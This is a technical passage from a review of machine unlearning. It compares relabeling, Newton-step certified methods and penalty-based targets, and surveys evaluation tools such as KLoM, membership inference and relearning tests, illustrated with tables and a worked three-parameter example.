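Their experiment on MNIST digits is still valuable because it compares parameters as well as outputs. The table shows the results of deleting one subclass of digits.

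| Model | Accuracy on the deleted images | Test accuracy | Mean squared distance from the retrained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 87.6% | 92.1% | 0 |
| Before unlearning | 100% | 94.6% | 0.0554 |
| Random wrong labels | 88.2% | 84.6% | 0.0566 |
| Labels from an untrained network | 87.6% | 83.3% | 0.0577 |
| MUSO | 87.3% | 92.1% | 0.0001 |

Unlearning with labels from an untrained network gave exactly the same accuracy on the deleted images as retraining, but it left the parameters slightly farther from the retrained model's than they were before unlearning. A developer who checked only that accuracy would have concluded that the method worked perfectly.

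For deep networks, Yang and colleagues apply the formula to the last layer and treat the layers below it as the feature map. Because the features change during training, they keep recomputing the labels, and the exactness proof no longer applies. They report that the method beat the two other relabeling methods on standard image datasets and was competitive with methods that select which weights to change.

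The extension has the same problem as pruning neurons in a two-layer network. The last layer of ResNet-18 receives only 512 features, and tens of thousands of retained images will normally span that space, so the "new" labels start out equal to the old ones. In practice the method computes an approximate projection that suppresses weak directions, so the labels do change somewhat. They probably change most when the deleted images' features differ from those of the retained images, which may be why the method's advantage was greatest for forgetting a whole class or subclass.

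### A penalty that restores a unique target

As with the ridge models described earlier, training with a penalty avoids the choice among perfect fits. In general, the parameters minimize

(sum of the losses on the training examples) + λR(θ),

where λ is positive and R is strongly convex, like the squared norm in ridge regression. If the losses are convex too, as in linear and logistic regression, this objective has exactly one minimizer for any dataset, however many parameters the model has. If there were two, the point halfway between them would have a lower value than either. The retrained model is then unique. The penalty is a softer version of the two-level definition, in which R only breaks ties between models that already fit the data equally well.

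The penalty also keeps the gradients from vanishing, because at the minimum the slope of the losses has to balance the slope of the penalty. This makes it possible to use Newton's method, which divides the gradient by the curvature of the objective to estimate where the minimum lies. In many dimensions the curvature is a matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian H, and a step on the retain-set objective L_r is

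θ ← θ − H⁻¹∇L_r(θ).

The gradient on the full dataset is zero at the trained parameters, so the retain-set gradient is the negative of the gradient of the deleted examples' losses. The Newton step is therefore gradient ascent on the deleted examples, rescaled by H⁻¹.

The three-parameter example shows how this escapes Theorem 2.1. With half the squared error as the loss and (λ/2)‖θ‖² as the penalty, a small λ makes the trained model miss the forgotten label by about λ. The gradient for that example is then about −λ(1, 1, 0). The curvature of the retain-set objective is 1 + λ along the first axis and only λ along the other two. The Newton step is therefore about

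−(λ/(1 + λ), 1, 0),

which tends to (0, −1, 0) as λ shrinks. That is the correct change, the same one that projection gives. The gradient shrinks in proportion to λ, but the inverse of the curvature grows at the same rate, so their product survives. At λ = 0 the gradient is exactly zero and no finite matrix can rescue it. The calculation also becomes delicate when λ is very small, because tiny errors in the gradient grow along with the signal.

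### One Newton step or two

For squared error with a ridge penalty, one Newton step gives exactly the retrained model, because the objective is quadratic. For other losses, such as the logistic loss, the step leaves a small error, and the developer adds random noise to hide any trace of the deleted data in that error. Guo and colleagues, among others, had concluded that one step was enough, but they assumed far more examples than parameters.

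Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Machine Unlearning Under High Dimensional Regime*, study unlearning when the number of parameters m grows in proportion to the number of examples n. They assume normally distributed inputs, a smooth convex loss and a strongly convex penalty. Their certificate is the earlier (ε, δ) bound with δ = 0 and the same noise added to the retrained model. The bound must hold for almost every dataset. They conclude that one step is unreliable even for a single deletion, but two steps are enough for any fixed number of deletions.

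*Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about one step in the same setting. Auddy, Maleki and Zou also co-wrote the earlier paper. The new paper uses a different certificate. An adversary sees the parameters and has to decide whether they came from unlearning or from retraining, and this must be at least as hard as telling apart two bell curves of width 1 whose centers are ε apart.

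The choice of certificate determines how much noise the developer must add. Let e be the distance between the Newton result and the retrained parameters. The stricter certificate requires noise from a Laplace-type distribution, with typical length m·e/ε. Gaussian noise of length √m·e/ε is enough for the other certificate. In the scaling that both papers use, noise changes a typical prediction by the noise's length divided by √m.

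If n = m = 10,000 and ε = 1, the error for a single deletion after one step is about 1/√n, or 0.01, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Newton steps | Noise | Length of the noise | Typical change in a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Laplace | 100 | 1 |
| Two | Laplace | 1 | 0.01 |
| One | Gaussian | 1 | 0.01 |

The parameter vector has a length of about 100 in this scaling, so the Laplace noise added after one Newton step is larger than the parameters. Using Gaussian noise instead reduces its size by as much as a second Newton step would.

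The older certificate is stricter because it limits the likelihood ratio for every possible outcome, whereas under the Gaussian certificate a few rare outcomes can be strong evidence that the model was once trained on the data. Pandey and colleagues call the older certificate suboptimal because it fits poorly with the natural ways of adding noise, but someone who needs the stricter guarantee still has a reason to take two steps. Zou and colleagues found that retraining from scratch took between 4 and 20 Newton steps, so two steps save at least half the work.

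The negative result about one step is also less firm than the positive ones, because it relies on an upper bound on the error that Zou and colleagues acknowledge they have not proved to be sharp. In their simulations, though, the error shrank at about the predicted rate of 1/√n.

Both guarantees limit how many examples can be deleted at once. The one-step result requires fewer than about n^(1/4) deletions, which is 10 for 10,000 examples. With more Newton steps, the older analysis allows up to about n^(1/3), or roughly 21. Beyond that, the trained model may be too far from the retrained one for Newton's method to converge quickly. Neither result covers neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

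### How width changes the ranking

Alon and Dar provide the best evidence on overparameterization itself in neural networks. They varied the width of three image classifiers from 1% to 100% of the standard number of channels. ResNet-18 began to fit CIFAR-10 perfectly at 20% of its standard width, where it has about 4% of its usual parameters, so the standard network is far into the overparameterized range.

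At each width they retuned and compared SCRUB, NegGrad (called NegGrad+ above) and ℓ1-sparse unlearning, which trains on the retain set with a penalty on the absolute values of the parameters. They scored the methods on two goals. For privacy, the error on the forgotten examples should match the error on new examples from the same classes. For bias removal, the error on the forgotten examples should be as high as possible. In both cases, accuracy on other data should stay high.

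For privacy, all three methods generally gave the best balance in wide networks. Some narrow networks also scored well, but mainly because they had never memorized the examples. For bias removal, the ranking of the methods depended on width. SCRUB and NegGrad, which use the forget set, did better as the networks got wider. The ℓ1 method, which does not use the forget set, failed in wide networks more than in narrow ones. A wide network has memorized the biased examples and already fits the retained ones, so the retained data do little to change it.

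Alon and Dar also looked at where in the input space unlearning changed the predictions. They drew 300 planes, each through three training images, one of them a forgotten image, and compared the predicted classes at 5,625 points per plane before and after unlearning. In wide networks, unlearning could change the predictions close to a forgotten image while leaving them mostly intact elsewhere. In narrow networks, it tended to change them less near the forgotten images and more everywhere else.

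The bias-removal score rewards errors that a retrained model might not make, so the ℓ1 method's poor score doesn't prove that it was farther from retraining than the others. The study also did not include MinNorm-OG, which also ignores the forget set but shrinks the parameters much more selectively. It is an open question whether this selectivity is enough to avoid the same failure in wide networks.

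## Checking whether the forgotten data are gone

The easiest check after unlearning is whether the new model still fits the retain set. If it doesn't, the method damaged the model or stopped too soon. Passing this check is no evidence of deletion, because the trained parameters θ* fit the retain set just as well before unlearning.

In a linear model, the developer can also measure the distance to the minimum-norm target θ_r*. By Pythagoras' theorem, this distance splits into two parts for any parameters θ:

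‖θ − θ_r*‖² = ‖P(θ) − θ_r*‖² + ‖θ − P(θ)‖²,

where P projects onto the retained span. The errors on the retained examples determine P(θ) − θ_r*, but they do not depend on θ − P(θ) at all. In the three-parameter example, the trained model (2, 1, 0) makes no error on the retained input, yet it is at distance 1 from the target (2, 0, 0). The developer can compute both parts from the retain set alone, so for a linear model this check is conclusive. For a linear network, the same calculation works for the effective linear predictor, although it does not detect canceling weights inside the layers.

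The target is unknown in a deep network, but when R is the parameter norm, the Lagrange condition that holds where MinNorm-OG comes to rest gives a partial test. If the output gradients on the retained examples are linearly independent and a substantial part of θ lies outside their span, the model is not the target.

### Why low accuracy on the forget set is the wrong goal

Suppose the training examples are independent draws from one population, and the developer picks the forget set without looking at them. Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* that the retrained model then has the same expected loss on the forgotten examples as on new examples from that population. So when the developer deletes examples at random, it is a mistake to count a method as better the more errors it causes on the forgotten examples, as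 many evaluations do.

The retrained model depends only on the retained examples. Once those are fixed, the forgotten examples are still independent draws that had no effect on the model, so they are just like new test examples. This proof works for any training method, and for accuracy as well as loss.

If a retrained classifier gets 95% of unseen images right, it should get about 95% of the forgotten ones right. With 100 forgotten images, the chance variation in this figure is about plus or minus two percentage points. A method that lowers it to 20% has moved the model away from the retrained one.

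Wu and colleagues tested a method that slightly alters training images in directions meant to imitate the effect of deletion. On CIFAR-10, the best of these alterations raised the loss on forgotten images relative to retained ones, but the effect was either too small to matter or came with heavy damage to the model. In all three runs, the method failed the deletion test they had set in advance. They also found that the method's changes to the labels were too small for 32-bit numbers to represent, so that part of the method had no effect.

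The proposition does not apply if someone chose the forget set for its content, such as mislabeled images or one person's photographs. A retrained model may then have almost any accuracy on that set, and the right loss differs from one example to the next. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, call this the missing targets problem, because the developer doesn't know these losses without retraining. When they ran SCRUB on CIFAR-10, different images reached the right value at different times and many overshot it, so no single stopping point suited them all. Georgiev and colleagues note in a plain-language account of the work that a language model never trained on the Harry Potter books could still complete some of the books' more ordinary sentences, because other books contain similar ones.

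### Comparing outputs with many retrained models

Retraining a deep network gives different parameters for each random seed, so evaluators usually compare outputs rather than parameters. They need many retrained models to know which outputs retraining normally produces.

Georgiev and colleagues built a metric called KLoM, short for KL divergence of margins, on this idea. A classifier's margin on an example measures how strongly it favors the correct class over the others. To compute KLoM for an example x, the evaluator

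1. trains 100 models on the retain set alone,
2. trains another 100 on the full training set and applies the unlearning method to each,
3. records every model's margin on x, clipped to lie between −100 and 100,
4. sorts each group's margins into 20 bins, and
5. compares the two histograms with the formula

KLoM(x) = Σ_b p_b ln(p_b / q_b),

where p_b is the share of retrained models in bin b and q_b is the share of unlearned ones. Identical histograms score 0. An empty bin would break the formula, so the evaluator gives it a share of 10⁻⁵ if the other group's bin is occupied. This limits the score to about 12.

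Even two groups of retrained models would rarely score exactly 0 against each other. If one retrained model in 100 falls in a bin that is empty for the other group, that model adds 0.01 · ln(0.01/10⁻⁵), or about 0.07, to the score. Scoring a second group of retrained models against the first shows how much of a method's score is noise.

Georgiev and colleagues compute KLoM separately for forgotten, retained and unseen examples. They report the 95th percentile as well as the mean, because a mean can hide serious damage to a few examples. Their forget sets included random images and groups of similar ones, such as dogs facing the same way. The earlier methods they tested often scored worse overall than leaving the trained model unchanged.

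KLoM takes far too much computation for a single deletion request, and anyone who has retrained 100 models could use one of them instead of unlearning. It is useful for testing a method on small problems before relying on it for large ones.

A method that is exact in Block and colleagues' sense can fail KLoM, just as it can fail Brimhall and colleagues' test. If the method always reaches the same unique target, all 100 of its margins on x fall in one bin. If half the retrained models' margins fall in that bin and half in another, KLoM is about 5. However, Georgiev and colleagues allow the reference to be any distribution of useful models that does not depend on the forget set, so the minimum-norm model can replace the retrained ones where it can be computed.

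### Guessing who was in the training set

In membership inference, an attacker guesses from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training set. To test unlearning, the attacker tries to tell forgotten examples from ones the model never saw. The right result is not always 50% accuracy, which is chance, because if the forgotten images are unusual, even a model retrained without them will produce different outputs for them than for ordinary test images. Wu and colleagues therefore compare each membership score with the retrained model's score, and do not count a lower score as better.

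A more powerful attack, U-LiRA, fits two bell curves for each example, one to the outputs of many models that unlearned it and one to the outputs of models retrained without it. It then classifies a model as unlearned or retrained according to which curve better matches the model's output on that example. The attack typically requires around 2,000 unlearning runs.

A ruined model can pass U-LiRA. Georgiev and colleagues describe an unlearning method that leaves a classifier with a margin of 7 on every input. The attacker then always guesses that the model unlearned the example, which is right for every forgotten example and wrong for every unseen one. Its accuracy therefore averages 50%, the same as if unlearning had been perfect. They also produced this effect in practice, using gradient ascent with too large a step size, which brought U-LiRA close to 50% while lowering accuracy on unseen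 images by 20%. KLoM would detect both failures, because the retrained models' margins are quite different from those of the ruined models.

### Training the model further

A model can pass all of these checks and still retain information about the forgotten data that a little more training can recover. Researchers had seen this happen in language models, where it is hard to say what a model should know after unlearning. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) studied the problem in image classifiers small enough to retrain without the forgotten data, so they could compare every result with the retrained model.

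In the main experiment, they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs and then made it forget 500 of the 5,000 airplane images. They chose the least typical airplanes, which a model rarely classifies correctly unless it has trained on them. With typical or randomly chosen airplanes, the retrained model was already almost perfect on the forget set, as Wu and colleagues' proposition would suggest, so the test had nothing to detect. After unlearning, they fine-tuned each model for 10 epochs on the retain set, either alone or with 10 or 100 of the forgotten images added, and measured accuracy on the other forgotten images.

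The retrained model got just under 50% of these right, and fine-tuning on the retain set hardly changed that. Several unlearned models also started near 50%, but got nearly 100% right after fine-tuning on the retain set alone. This happened with SCRUB, random relabeling and Circuit Breakers, which pushes the network's internal representations of the forgotten images away from their original values. TAR, a method designed to make language models resist such fine-tuning attacks, gave no added protection.

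A simple membership test had not detected the problem. Its accuracy was 51.6% against SCRUB and 55.0% against Circuit Breakers, compared with 52.2% against the retrained model. It clearly flagged only random relabeling, with 94.8% accuracy.

The pattern was similar for atypical images from all ten classes, and on two other datasets. On Imagenette, which has larger pictures, fine-tuning raised SCRUB's accuracy on the forgotten images from 85.7% to 93.4%, while the retrained model's accuracy fell from 67.5% to 63.5%. Recovery was weaker when the researchers fine-tuned on new images from the same distribution instead of the retained images, apparently because the network had already trained on the retained images together with the forgotten ones.

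The three-parameter example shows one way that retained data can restore a forgotten label. Suppose a method lowers the output on the forgotten input from 3 to the correct 2 by changing the wrong weight, giving weights of (1, 1, 0) instead of (2, 0, 0). Training on the retained example returns the first weight to 2, and the output on the forgotten input goes back to 3. This cannot happen to the correct model, because training on the retained input (1, 0, 0) never changes the second weight. In this example, the mistake could have been detected from the poor fit to the retained label. In a deep network, the damage may fall mostly on the forgotten images, which makes it much harder to notice.

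Fine-tuning on the retain set alone does not change a model that already fits that set perfectly under squared error, so it cannot test whether the forgotten data are gone. The evaluator has to include some forgotten examples and compare how quickly the model relearns them with how quickly a retrained model learns them. For example, a small training step on the forgotten example reduces the error 2.5 times as much in the linear network with canceling weights as in the network with the smallest parameter norm.

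### Remedies that move the model farther away

Siddiqui and colleagues noticed that the methods that resisted relearning best had moved the parameters farthest from θ*. They therefore tried three methods that increase this separation:

- Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set.
- Weight Dist Reg maximizes the distance from θ* while minimizing the loss on the retain set.
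- CBFT, or connectivity-based fine-tuning, raises the loss at the midpoint between θ* and the new model.

Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg resisted relearning much better than earlier methods, while CBFT was less effective. The table compares Weight Distortion with fine-tuning on the retain set under weight decay, the earlier method closest to a minimum-norm target. All figures are for the atypical airplanes.

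| Method | Epochs of unlearning | Forget-set accuracy after unlearning | Forget-set accuracy after retain-only fine-tuning | Test accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 1 | 100% | 100% | 93.7% |
| Weight decay | 10 | 94.5% | 99.3% | 93.4% |
| Weight decay | 100 | 41.8% | 66.1% | 92.8% |
| Weight Distortion | 1 | 43.5% | 61.1% | 90.1% |
| Weight Distortion | 10 | 52.8% | 61.4% | 89.9% |
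| Weight Distortion | 100 | 45.8% | 58.6% | 89.6% |

Weight Distortion works after a single epoch, which matters because 100 epochs of unlearning took about 2.5 hours, while the original training took only 3 hours. But it lowers test accuracy by about three percentage points, and accuracy on the forgotten images still rises above the retrained model's. Weight Dist Reg was also sensitive to its settings, and it lost its resistance on the larger ResNet-34 when run with the values chosen for ResNet-18.

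### Whether distance is a sign of deletion

If models farther from θ* tend to resist relearning more, a method that minimizes the change will tend to favor models that relearn the forgotten data more easily. This is a serious objection to choosing the nearest model that meets a removal condition, especially a condition on outputs, which a small change can often satisfy by suppressing the forgotten data without removing them.

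This objection is weaker against the simplest-model target, because Block and colleagues' definition does not reward closeness to θ*. The weight-decay results are mildly encouraging for that target, because weight decay also favors a small norm and, with enough epochs, was among the more resistant of the older methods.

The objection applies more strongly to the way Block and colleagues compute the change, because their method penalizes large changes. In MinNorm-OG, the penalty applies to each step separately, measured from the current parameters, so many small steps can still take the model far from θ*. But a run with a large λ and few steps would end close to θ*. MinNorm-OG's scores are based only on the model's outputs, so they don't show whether it would resist relearning.

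A model's distance from θ* can't by itself determine whether it has forgotten the data. In the three-parameter example, the model with parameters (2, 1, 5) is five times as far from θ* as the correct model, but it still outputs 3 on the forgotten input. A model close to θ* can also make predictions that resemble a retrained model's. Georgiev and colleagues fine-tuned trained classifiers to copy the outputs of retrained ones, using less than 5% of the computation of retraining, and concluded that such models exist for the forget sets they studied. This doesn't show whether those models would resist relearning the forgotten data.

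In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested the distance rule on language models. In one experiment, they added random noise to a model with 14 billion parameters, which moved the parameters about as far as their own unlearning method did. The noise lowered accuracy on questions about hacking from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, only from 58.3% to 56.2%, so the model had forgotten almost nothing. Accuracy did not recover after fine-tuning because there was almost nothing to relearn, and the noisy model therefore looked robust by both distance and relearning.

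They propose a score called FRAG, which depends on which weights changed. If D lists the squared change in each weight, F rates each weight's importance for forgotten text relative to retained text, and R rates the reverse, then

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The score is high if the changes fall on weights that matter mostly for the forgotten text. Chen and colleagues compared it with distance on 30 unlearned models, attacking each with a mixture of forgotten and retained text. FRAG's rank correlation with the amount relearned was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for distance, where −1 would be a perfect prediction. When they left out the models made by their own method, the figures were −0.74 and −0.10.

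Their explanation matches the linear theory. The gradient for a weight contains the activation that enters it, so training on retained text cannot change a weight that receives no input from that text. An edit to such a weight survives retain-only fine-tuning, just as the second weight in the three-parameter example stays at zero. MinNorm-OG's constraint preserves the retained outputs in a similar way, so this evidence is somewhat more favorable to it than to the distance rule. The protection weakens once the attacker has some of the text that was meant to be forgotten, because that text sends input to the edited weights again. Chen and colleagues' pruning method, which sets weights of this kind to zero, also did considerable damage, lowering the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 78.8% to 66.8%.

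A failure to relearn is ambiguous. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) studied 11 versions of an 8-billion-parameter model. Those that unlearning had barely changed recovered almost nothing, as did those whose general abilities had collapsed. Two versions with changes specific to the target topic regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy. Gains are also hard to compare between methods that start from different accuracies. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) addresses this by saving each model throughout unlearning and comparing versions that had forgotten equally well before the relearning attack.

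### Paths between models

An evaluator can also study the change by measuring the performance of models between θ* and the unlearned model θ′. These models have parameters (1 − t)θ* + tθ′, with t going from 0 to 1. A sharp rise in the loss along this line is called a barrier. Two models with no barrier on the straight line between them are linearly mode connected, which researchers often take as a sign that they work in similar ways internally.

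Siddiqui and colleagues found a barrier between θ* and the retrained model, but none between θ* and the models that relearned most easily, such as SCRUB's. They judged checking for a barrier less reliable than measuring distance. The absence of a barrier cannot prove that deletion failed. In linear models, every point on the line from θ* to its projection fits the retain set perfectly, so even exact deletion produces no barrier.

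In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) followed such paths mainly in language models. Models along much of the line from the original to the unlearned model behaved almost like the original, and strong forgetting appeared only in certain regions. On a benchmark of news articles and books, verbatim copying of the text declined first and knowledge of its content later. A method that stops after a small change may therefore have removed only the copying. This danger comes with deep models, since in a linear model the output on a forgotten input changes at a constant rate along the line.

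Most unlearned models also had a barrier between them and a retrained model, even when the two were equally useful. The exception was models unlearned with negative preference optimization, a gentler form of gradient ascent. Cheng and Amiri infer that most methods reach their results by a different mechanism from retraining. This is plausible, but two models retrained with different seeds can also have a barrier between them, so the comparison needs that barrier as a baseline.

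They warn evaluators that unlearned models with no barrier between them can have almost the same accuracy but differ greatly in how much they reveal about their training data. Along one smooth path between two such models, forgetting and retained knowledge stayed nearly constant, while a measure of privacy leakage varied across its full range, from −100 to +100.

Cheng and Amiri also averaged the parameters of five models along such a path. The averaged model resisted relearning from ordinary Wikipedia text better than a model produced by standard unlearning. Its accuracy on the WMDP questions was also lower, at 21.5% instead of 24.1%, but this gain is less meaningful because both figures are below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

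The table lists common signs of failure and what to check next.

| Sign | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The outputs and parameters barely change | The gradients vanished, or the update was too small to register | Measure the part of the parameters outside the retained span, where possible |
| After random deletion, accuracy is much lower on forgotten examples than on unseen ones | The method overshot | Compare margins with those of retrained models |
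| Membership inference is at chance, but test accuracy has dropped | The model is damaged | Compute KLoM on unseen examples |
| Forget-set accuracy jumps after training on retained data | The method suppressed the data without removing them | Fine-tune a retrained model in the same way |
| Nothing returns after further training | The data are gone, the model never forgot them, or it has collapsed | Measure forgetting and general accuracy before the attack |
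| The outputs match retraining, but hidden units still respond to forgotten inputs | Canceling weights or surviving features | Compare hidden values and relearning speed with those of retrained models |
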